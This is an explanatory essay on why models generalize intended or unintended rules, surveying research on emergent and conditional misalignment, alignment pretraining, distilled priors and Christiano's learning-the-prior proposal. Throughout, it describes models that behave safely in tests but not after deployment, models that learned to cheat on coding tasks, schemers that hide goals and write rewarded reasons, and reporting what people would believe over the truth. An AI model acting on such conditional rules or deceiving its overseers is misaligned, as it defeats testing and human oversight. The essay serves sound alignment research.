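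### Later training and the model's own answers

Developers usually train a model on good behavior after other stages of training, rather than mixing all the data together. Wang and colleagues found that this works quickly, as measured on standard questions. They started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on harmful code. After about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead left 0.5 percent misaligned, so good behavior learned in one narrow domain can evidently spread to others, as bad behavior can.

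Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations to see what misalignment remained. The model behaved well on the standard questions, but 0.41 percent of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for a Python string, about ten times the rate without that request. The rate was 25 percent for the mixture that was 90 percent insecure code, so the later training removed nearly all of the conditional misalignment as well. Whether the remainder matters depends on how often such prompts occur and how much harm one bad answer can do.

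A more worrying case comes from a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which Dubiński and colleagues discuss. Models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks became broadly misaligned. Safety training on chat-like prompts then removed the misalignment in chats, but up to 70 percent of it remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent.

The source of the training answers matters too. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, under a system prompt that told the model to answer trivia wrongly. Developers use this technique, called inoculation prompting, in the hope that a model following an instruction is less likely to become generally dishonest. When tested without the prompt, the model behaved well. With the prompt, 21.6 percent of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned if another model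 had written the training answers, and 11.6 percent if GPT-4.1 had written them itself (on-policy data). With on-policy data, prompts that merely resembled the original no longer triggered any misalignment.

On-policy data probably helps because the model already tends to give those answers under that prompt, so training has less to change. But on-policy data made little difference for Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training answers also helped. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it cut the rate under the training prompt from 18.4 to 3.1 percent, perhaps because the reasoning includes the fact that the user wants a wrong answer. With empty reasoning tags, the rate was 6.3 percent, so part of the reduction came from the format alone.

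### What a condition costs

These results are mostly consistent with the trade-off between complexity and fit that Marty and colleagues tested on small image networks, although applying it to language models is still an extrapolation. When the training data has no good examples from outside the harmful domain, adding a condition to the rule makes it more complex without improving the fit, so the model misbehaves broadly. The model learns the conditional rule once there are enough of these examples for the better fit to outweigh the added complexity.

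Pretrained models seem to need little extra data to learn a conditional rule instead of a general one. When Kaczér and colleagues added 270 ordinary conversations to 5,400 examples of bad legal advice, misaligned answers to general questions fell from 25.3 to 2.3 percent.

An experiment with no good examples doesn't fit this account. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned three models only on bad medical advice, and every prompt told the model to answer between a start tag and an end tag. The rule "misbehave always" fit all of this data, so adding a condition would not have improved the fit, however many examples there were. Yet at most 1 percent of answers to general questions were misaligned when the prompt lacked the tag instruction, compared with 12.2 to 22.8 percent when it included the instruction. For models trained on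 the same advice without the instruction, 9.5 to 23.5 percent of answers were misaligned.

Reworded instructions about tags also triggered misalignment, so the models had learned more than a fixed string of words. In another version, every prompt told the model to begin with "it looks like a duck". An instruction to begin with "it quacks like a duck" triggered misalignment more often than the original did. The instruction made less difference for bad financial advice, where 6 to 16 percent of answers were misaligned without it.

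Fine-tuning starts from a model that already behaves well, so a rule's simplicity depends on how much training has to change the model. The trade-off account instead assumes that the model learns its whole rule from scratch. A conditional rule that produces bad behavior only after an odd instruction leaves the original behavior unchanged everywhere else. If the instruction is easy to detect, learning this rule may require no more change than learning the broad one, or even less.

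In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested when fine-tuned models learn a general rule and when they learn a conditional one. They trained two models to show each of four behaviors, such as mentioning goblins, under each of 15 system prompts. They scored narrowness as the rate of the behavior under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. Behaviors learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts, while those learned under more unusual prompts often didn't. The further a prompt moved the model's internal state from its default before training, the narrower the learned behavior tended to be, with average correlations of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

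They also changed the outcome by changing the distance. When they first trained a model to respond to a "playful" prompt as it did to no prompt, flattery learned later under the playful prompt spread much more, and its narrowness score fell from 26.0 to 5.6. The distance therefore seems to be part of the cause.

This helps reconcile the experiments. An ordinary coding request or medical question leaves the model in its default state, so training on it changes the model's behavior everywhere. An odd instruction about tags puts the model in a different state, and training can change its behavior in that state alone. An unconditional rule therefore tends to win when the training examples resemble the model's ordinary work, until there are enough contrary examples to favor a conditional one. When the examples already share a distinctive context, the model may learn the condition without contrary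 examples. The correlations could have other causes, though, and nobody seems to have measured how far Saxena's prompts move the model from its default state.

### From harmful behavior to safe behavior

This is partly good news for safety training. Developers teach safe behavior largely through ordinary conversations with the default assistant, and the same tendency that spreads misalignment should spread safe behavior to situations outside the training data. The quick recovery after 120 examples of secure code is a small demonstration. And if no training example contains a particular deployment cue, learning an exception that depends on that cue would not improve the model's fit to the training data.

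But safe behavior can also stay confined to the context where the model learned it. If all the safety examples look like tests or short chats, they share a distinctive context, as the tagged bad medical advice did. MacDiarmid and colleagues' models come close to this, since they still showed much of their misbehavior when acting as agents after safety training on chats. This is a milder version of the safe-until-deployment rule, and it arose without anyone planting a trigger.

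Large training sets contain many such contexts because different teams contribute data with different styles and formats. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) searched for behaviors that appear in the wrong context and found some in most of the models it covered, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Most of these behaviors weren't dangerous, but they show that commercial models also learn conditions their developers didn't intend.

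Fine-tuned models can also carry acceptable behavior into contexts where it is not acceptable. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four models on acceptable answers about choosing farm animals by sex. On questions about fairness between men and women, misaligned answers rose from at most 3.4 percent to between 29 and 51 percent. The training answers were meant to apply only to livestock, but the models did not consistently apply that condition. Adding general safety data did not reliably fix a similar problem with privacy, but adding good examples from the affected domain did.

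A model can prefer unconditional rules without preferring the rules people mean. This preference favors "safe" over "safe until deployment" if the model treats safe behavior as its default. The experiments provide much less evidence about scheming, since none of them trained a model to hide a goal. A schemer's goal stays the same after deployment, so a preference for unconditional rules wouldn't make a model less likely to learn it.

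## What could make a network's ordering match human intentions

The rules a network favors depend on its architecture, its starting weights, its training data and the information in its input. Developers choose all of these, so they can try to bring the network's ordering closer to their own. Some agreement might also arise without planning, because networks and people learn about the same world.

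### A shared world

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth calls one version of this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. A balloon contains about 10²³ molecules, but predicting its behavior requires little more than the temperature, pressure and volume of the gas. Wentworth suggests that for most systems, only a small summary like this matters at a distance, so very different learners should arrive at similar summaries and use them as concepts. An emerald's color affects everyone who looks at it, but whether the emerald is grue explains nothing beyond what its color and the date of its first examination already explain.

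In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks grow and learn more tasks, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. To test it, they compared which items different networks place close together. If an image network places a photograph of a lighthouse near one of a cliff, for instance, a language model might also place their captions near each other. More capable language models matched image networks more closely, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open how much of the remaining gap was noise.

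Later tests gave mixed results. In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that some standard measures give larger networks higher similarity scores by chance. When they corrected for this, networks still agreed to some extent about which items are neighbors, but most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Bilal Chughtai and colleagues as a reason for caution. In that study, small networks that learned the same mathematical task all used the same general method, but the components they learned differed between random starts.

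If networks and people end up with the same basic concepts, including safe behavior and deployment but not "safe until deployment", then the plain rule is shorter, though perhaps only slightly. In the earlier example, the exception added three bits, which made the odds 8 to 1 in favor of the plain rule. The difference between tests and real use is a good candidate for a natural abstraction, since it predicts whether payments go through and whether anyone reads an email.

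### What human text passes on

Language models learn mostly from human writing, which reflects human concepts more directly than the physical world does. Pretraining rewards a model for giving high probability to the words people used, so a word's past use becomes part of the model's description language. Suppose "green" makes up one in 10,000 words of the training text and "grue" one in a billion. A code based on those frequencies would use about 13 bits for "green" and about 30 for "grue", which makes code length a rough measure of Goodman's entrenchment.

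Human text contains the parts of the safe-until-deployment rule, and it also contains many novels and research papers in which machines betray their makers. A model can therefore also learn from people to expect an AI system to follow the rule.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such writing changes what models do. They compared four language models that differed only in the material about AI in their training text. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (word fragments). One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, a filter removed most documents about AI, as well as documents about evil machines and similar characters, together about 9 percent of the pretraining text. The other two models got ordinary text plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and science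 fiction, in which an AI system faced a high-stakes choice and chose badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI system designing its own successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the system's own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers based the other 1,503 on textbooks and used them to test whether the effect spread beyond those situations. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices.

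| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most AI text removed | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary text plus AI systems choosing badly | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary text plus AI systems choosing well | 9 | 6 |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the effect carried over to the textbook questions. Adding more bad examples made little difference, perhaps because ordinary text already contains plenty.

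All four models then went through the same further training as assistants. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the good examples still chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model with ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of base training gave most of the benefit, and average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by at most four percentage points. It is less clear why, after the assistant training, the model that had read about AI systems choosing badly was also less misaligned than the one with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for later training to target.

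These are large effects for 1 percent of the data, but the scenarios state the choice openly and offer two answers. They also measure what a model predicts an AI assistant would choose, which may differ from what the model does with real tools. The documents are ambiguous in the same way as tests, because a story in which an AI system behaves well fits both "this system is safe" and "this system has not yet had a good chance to seize control". Writers can reduce this ambiguity with stories about systems that people have used for decades and that never took any of their many chances to seize control. Each such story is evidence that the system would not act at the first good opportunity, but it doesn't show whether the system is waiting for an event that none of the stories include.

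Unlike tests, stories can describe situations too dangerous to stage. Developers can write thousands of documents in which an AI system has a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe, knows that it isn't being tested, and still behaves safely. These results suggest that models partly carry over what they read about AI systems to their own actions. If they do, such documents supply examples of safe behavior after a deployment cue, which the tests lack.

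### Distilling a prior into a network

Pretraining passes on human concepts in whatever proportions people happen to have written about them. A more controlled approach is to write down the prior one wants and train a network to have it. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried this with formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. (*Nature Communications* published the work in 2025.)

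McCoy and Griffiths began with a Bayesian model that builds languages from basic operations, such as joining two pieces or repeating a piece one or more times. Repeating AB, for example, gives the language AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. Languages that need fewer operations have a higher prior probability. They drew thousands of languages from this prior and used them for meta-learning, which trains a network to learn well. In each round, a copy of the network trained briefly on strings from one language and was then tested on other strings from it. They used the copy's errors to adjust the original network's starting weights, so that a new copy would learn that language better.

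The network with the distilled prior was tested on 56 languages that were new to it. It came close to the Bayesian model, while an ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian model to reach the same score. The network with the distilled prior was also much faster, taking at most two and a half minutes to learn a language, while the Bayesian model took between one minute and seven days.

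The network could also learn from 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to their children, far more than the Bayesian model could handle. The prior made little difference overall. Perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, was 19.67 with the distilled prior and 19.75 without it. The gap was wider with less data, and a small network trained on one thirty-second of the text had a perplexity of 51.2 with the prior and 57.4 without it.

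In *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024) applied the method to concepts that people can learn from a few examples, using a prior that favors short logical formulas. Psychologists have measured the human ordering on similar tasks. In principle, developers could use the same method to install a prior that ranks "safe" well above "safe until deployment". One practical obstacle is that McCoy and Griffiths found the distillation less effective for transformers than for the older type of network they used.

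Two later papers dispute that the networks acquire the prior at all. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, built a set of 5,000 languages and varied whether simple or complex ones came up more often in meta-learning. If networks absorb the prior behind their training languages, they should generalize worse when complex languages come up more often, but networks could do just as well when the training didn't favor simple languages. Meta-learning on one language could help as much as meta-learning on all 5,000 if that language required a useful mechanism, such as a counter. The benefit disappeared in a type of network that can't develop such counters. Goodale and colleagues conclude that meta-learning gives networks reusable parts rather than a preference for simple rules.

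Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, found that the network's apparent match with the Bayesian model depends on the test. The original score covered only the 25 most frequent strings of each language. In one language, AⁿBⁿ, some number of A's is followed by the same number of B's. After training on 1,000 strings with *n* no higher than 16, the network had a perfect score, but it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to *n* = 38. On longer strings, it predicted the end too early. With 100,000 training strings, the limit was 45. The Bayesian model had learned the true rule, which works for every *n*.

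So the network had learned something like "equal numbers of A's and B's, up to about 38". This is a grue-like rule, and a test on common strings can't distinguish it from the intended one.

Well and colleagues also object to the word "prior" because, in their view, a Bayesian prior has to be part of what training optimizes, whereas meta-learning only sets the starting weights. Starting weights also affect which rule a network ends up with, so this objection is partly about terminology. Their evidence that the bias wears off is more serious. McCoy and Griffiths had trained on each language for only 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues continued to about 55 passes, the networks kept improving on the training strings but did worse on new ones, most clearly in languages with many possible strings. A developer who used meta-learning to instill a preference for safe rules would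 have to check that it survived all later training.

### Fitting human judgments of similarity

Researchers can collect human judgments and fit a network to them instead of designing a prior. Muttenthaler and colleagues did this for pictures in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2025. They used a task in which people see three pictures and choose the one that doesn't belong. Someone who groups a car with an airplane may be thinking of both as large metal vehicles.

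According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking*, the main difference researchers found between people and networks is that human knowledge forms a hierarchy, from fine distinctions such as "pet dog" to broad ones such as "animal", while networks often fail to capture all of its levels. People can't judge enough pictures to retrain a large network directly, so the researchers first trained a teacher network to imitate human similarity judgments, then used it to adjust the representations of other networks. Google DeepMind (2025), where some of the researchers worked, reports that the adjusted networks were more robust and generalized better.

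This puts Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces to practical use, and researchers could try the same with conduct. Suppose people see descriptions of an AI system lying during a test, lying in real use, and telling the truth during a test. Most would probably say the truthful one is the odd one out. A network that instead chose the lie in real use would be treating the setting as the more important difference. Training on many such judgments might bring the two kinds of lie closer together in the network's representation, so that what it learned about one would generalize more easily to the other. But the results so far concern pictures of objects, and even after training, the network could still detect the cue that distinguishes a test from real use.

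### Letting people supply the prior

In *Better priors as a safety problem* (2020), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that neural networks generalize badly because they start from the wrong prior. If a description language is poor enough, the shortest description of some data may begin by defining a better language. For example, if a language requires every character to be written ten times, a 1,000-character program takes 10,000 characters. But if an interpreter for an ordinary language is 200 characters long, it takes 2,000, and the program can follow in its ordinary form, for a total of 3,000.

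Christiano worries that something similar might happen in training. A network with a poor prior might do best by learning a reasoner with a better prior. That reasoner could have its own goals and predict well only as long as doing so served those goals, which would make it a schemer.

Christiano's companion essay, *Learning the prior* (2020), proposes to have people do the generalizing. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains the idea in detail. Suppose *D* is a large set of past questions *x* with known answers *y*, and *D*\* is a set of new questions that differ from the old ones, such as forecasts for the coming decade. The usual method trains a network on *D* and applies it to *D*\*, so the network's own bias decides how to get from one to the other. Christiano's method introduces *Z*, a text of background assumptions, which might contain a few rules for extending trends and some estimates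 of important quantities. It then works as follows:

1. People judge how plausible a given *Z* is before seeing the data, which gives a prior P(*Z*).
2. People answer individual questions while assuming that *Z* is true, which gives P(*y* | *x*, *Z*). Networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgment, so that nobody has to make millions of them.
3. A search looks for the text *Z*\* with the highest value of

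   log P(*Z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *Z*),

   where the sum runs over all the examples in *D*.
4. People use *Z*\* to answer a random sample of the questions in *D*\*.
5. A network learns to imitate those answers and then handles the rest of *D*\*.

Nobody has to read all of *D*, and the networks only ever generalize to questions from the same source as the ones they trained on. Suppose one *Z* states that emeralds are green and another that they are grue. Both give every emerald in the records the same probability, so the sums are equal and only P(*Z*) differs. People find grue much less plausible, so the *Z* with green scores higher, and the human ordering replaces the network's at the step where the two could disagree.

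People can write a *Z* of a few pages and judge it as a whole, but a predictor based on it would be no better than a well-briefed person. To compete with ordinary networks, *Z* would have to be more like a library, and people would need other AI systems to find the relevant passages and argue about what they imply. Christiano later came to think *Z* might have to resemble the structure of the network itself, and Geoffrey Irving reached a similar view in 2022. People would then have to judge the plausibility of something as large and obscure as the weights they had hoped not to rely on. Beth Barnes, who also worked on the idea, has said that they had no version that seemed likely to work, though she thought the direction was right. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that the proposal might then amount to interpretability research, which tries to translate what a network has learned into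 terms people can follow.

A second difficulty would remain even if people could judge *Z* perfectly. The last step guarantees good answers only on average, and a rare catastrophic answer may not appear in the sample. Suppose a network learns from 10,000 human answers and then handles 100,000 new questions. If it gives a catastrophic answer at random to one question in 100,000, there is a 90 percent chance that no such answer comes up in training, and a 63 percent chance that at least one comes up in use. This can happen even if nothing signals to the network that it has been deployed. Christiano accepts this limit and regards rare failures as a problem that needs a separate solution. The proposal aims to ensure that people know which answers are right, so that they can then search for inputs on which the network gets them wrong.

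Sampling helps with common cues. If half of the questions in *D*\* mention a date after training, about half of the sample will too, and people's answers will cover them. But a sample of 10,000 has only a 1 percent chance of including a cue that appears in one question in a million. The method also assumes that people can draw a random sample of *D*\*, which isn't possible when the questions depend on events that haven't happened.

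### The truth and what people would believe

A related problem arises when nobody can check a model's answers. Suppose people reward the model when its answers look right. The rules "report the truth" and "report what people would believe" both fit those rewards, and they agree on every question where people can find out the truth. Christiano and colleagues illustrated the difference in 2021 with a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the vault's camera, a model that reports what people would believe will say the diamond is safe.

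This pair has the same form as green and grue, with "people can check it" in place of "someone examines it before *t*". Unlike a date, this condition can't be varied in the training data, because people would need examples of answers they can't check, and an answer stops being one as soon as they can check it.

Christiano argues that reporting what people would believe could be a simpler rule than reporting the truth (the honest rule), because it involves only information that people can verify, whereas the truth about an unverifiable matter may be more complicated. The strength of this argument depends on what the network already represents. A model of human beliefs is long because it has to include people's eyesight, background knowledge and common mistakes, but a network trained on human text already has most of this. To report the truth, the network would need a translation from its own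 concepts into human ones, and the translation is short only if the concepts are similar. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right about the concepts involved, the honest rule could be about as simple as reporting what people would believe, or simpler. For subjects where the network's concepts are unlike any human ones, the honest rule could be much more complex.

### Data that separate the rules

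The simplest remedy is to vary the cue where developers can. The agent that ran to the right instead of collecting the coin learned the intended goal once the coin's position varied in a few percent of levels. Similarly, developers can train and test a model on prompts with many dates, formats, tools and apparent levels of supervision, and reward safe behavior in all of them.

No finite set of examples can exclude every grue-like rule. For any set *T* of tested inputs, let *c*(*x*) be 0 if *x* is in *T* and 1 otherwise, and let *s* be 1 for safe behavior and 0 for unsafe behavior. The rule *s* ⊕ *c* = 1 then passes every test and is unsafe on every other input. Twenty yes-or-no cues have 1,048,576 combinations, so more than a million remain untested after 10,000 tests. For each of these, there is a rule that fails only on that combination.

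Varied data can ensure that rules which pass every test but misbehave elsewhere are long. If the 10,000 tested combinations have nothing in common, a rule that behaves well on exactly those combinations has to list them, which takes about 80,000 bits. A prior that halves with each added bit gives such a rule almost no probability. Shorter rules depend on a few cues at once. Suppose each cue is present in a random half of the tests. A rule that misbehaves whenever one particular cue is present fails about 5,000 tests, while a rule that misbehaves only when ten particular cues are present together fails about ten. With fourteen cues, the rule has a slightly better than even chance of passing every test, but it is longer because it has to name all fourteen.

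This argument holds only if the tests have no short description in common. If they all share a feature that real use lacks, "behave well when that feature is present" is a short rule that varying the other cues won't rule out. The feature might be a writing style, which developers can correct once they notice it, or something they can't change, such as the absence of real harm in a test. A capable model could look directly for evidence that the harm isn't real, for example by checking whether a supposed company has a history outside the conversation.

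Examples that separate the intended rule from a shortcut also have to be common enough to matter. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn that the trade-off between complexity and fit, which appeared in the experiments with digits and with the mouse, could favor a simple misaligned solution over a complex aligned one while data are limited. Suppose the intended rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a shortcut, but the shortcut fits each separating example 10 bits worse. If one example in 10,000 separates them, the shortcut's fit is only 0.001 bits worse per example on average, and the intended rule doesn't overtake it until there are a million examples.

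### Keeping the cue out of the input

Developers can also prevent a network from following an unwanted rule by withholding the information that the rule needs. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with arithmetic in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. To compute add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result, a model doubles 2 to get 4, squares 4 to get 16 and keeps the 6, then adds 1 to get 7. A standard model writes every step in one text and can see everything it has written. A recursive model opens a fresh context for each subproblem, solves it there, and passes back only the answer.

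Yang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same calculations and planted shortcuts in the data. In one set, a value from deep inside the calculation always equaled the final answer, so a model with access to that value could copy it. On new problems of the same kind, the standard model got at least 99.7 percent right in all six versions of the experiment. When the researchers broke the link between the shortcut and the answer, it got 0.3 to 14.7 percent right, and most of its answers matched the shortcut. The recursive model, which had no access to the shortcut, got 86.0 to 99.7 percent right.

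The standard model was able to represent the intended rule, but the shortcut was simpler. Yang and colleagues describe the remedy as a change of description language. Let Π(*x*) be the part of the input *x* that the model can see. The length of a rule *f* is then

L_Π(*f*) = the length of the shortest *g* such that *f*(*x*) = *g*(Π(*x*)) for every *x*,

and it is infinite if no such *g* exists. A rule that depends on hidden text has infinite length, however simple it would be for a model that could see everything. Yang and colleagues also prove a kind of converse. If a learner that sees the full text finds a fitting rule shorter than the best rule for the visible part, there must be some subproblem in the training data that it solves correctly in its original surroundings but not on its own.

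So in deployment, a model can't follow *s* ⊕ *c* if Π removes every sign of *c*. Removing those signs resembles Carnap's proposal to exclude predicates that mention particular times, except that it restricts the network's input instead of the words in a definition. This may be practical for a narrow task. A program that sorts insurance claims by type doesn't need today's date or information about whether its output has real effects.

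A general assistant needs much more information. It has to know the date to book a flight and see the payment system to use it. Even if developers hide the obvious cues, a capable model may infer that it has been deployed from what remains, such as the variety and messiness of real requests. Developers also have to know beforehand which information the intended rule doesn't need. This is obvious in arithmetic, where the answer to a subproblem never depends on the larger problem around it, but the right way to act often depends on context. A request for a drug's lethal dose may deserve one answer in a hospital's system and another in a chat with someone in distress.

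The guarantee also covers only subproblems that appeared in training. On calculations more than five times as long as the longest in training, the recursive model's accuracy fell to 76.4 percent because some subproblems were longer than any it had seen. The standard model got 9.7 percent of the same calculations right.

### Training on reasons

People usually explain a rule by giving the reason for it, and the reason often covers cases that the examples leave open. Someone who learns that a medicine must be refrigerated because heat destroys it will also keep it out of a hot car. OpenAI takes a similar approach to its models' conduct in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). It argues that more capable models need judgment in cases that instructions don't cover, and it is exploring training methods meant to teach models why its principles matter.

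A model's stated reasons can help distinguish two rules that produce the same behavior in every test. A model that refuses to help poison a reservoir because people would die has the same reason to refuse after deployment, while one that refuses because it is being tested does not. Suppose a model following the plain rule cites the deaths 90 percent of the time, and one following the conditional rule does so 60 percent of the time. Each training example that includes this reason then multiplies the odds in favor of the plain rule by 1.5, and 20 such examples multiply them by more than 3,000. Examples that show only the refusal would leave the odds unchanged.

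Some indirect evidence suggests that this can work. Dubiński and colleagues found that including written reasoning in the training answers reduced conditional misalignment, although part of the effect came from the format alone. The calculation also assumes that a model's stated reasons depend on the rule it follows. GPT-4 could state a correct rule for a set of examples and then fail to apply it, so a model can learn to write good reasons without its behavior depending on them. A schemer would write whatever reasons its developers rewarded, so it would also give the first kind of reason 90 percent of the time, and each example would leave the odds unchanged.
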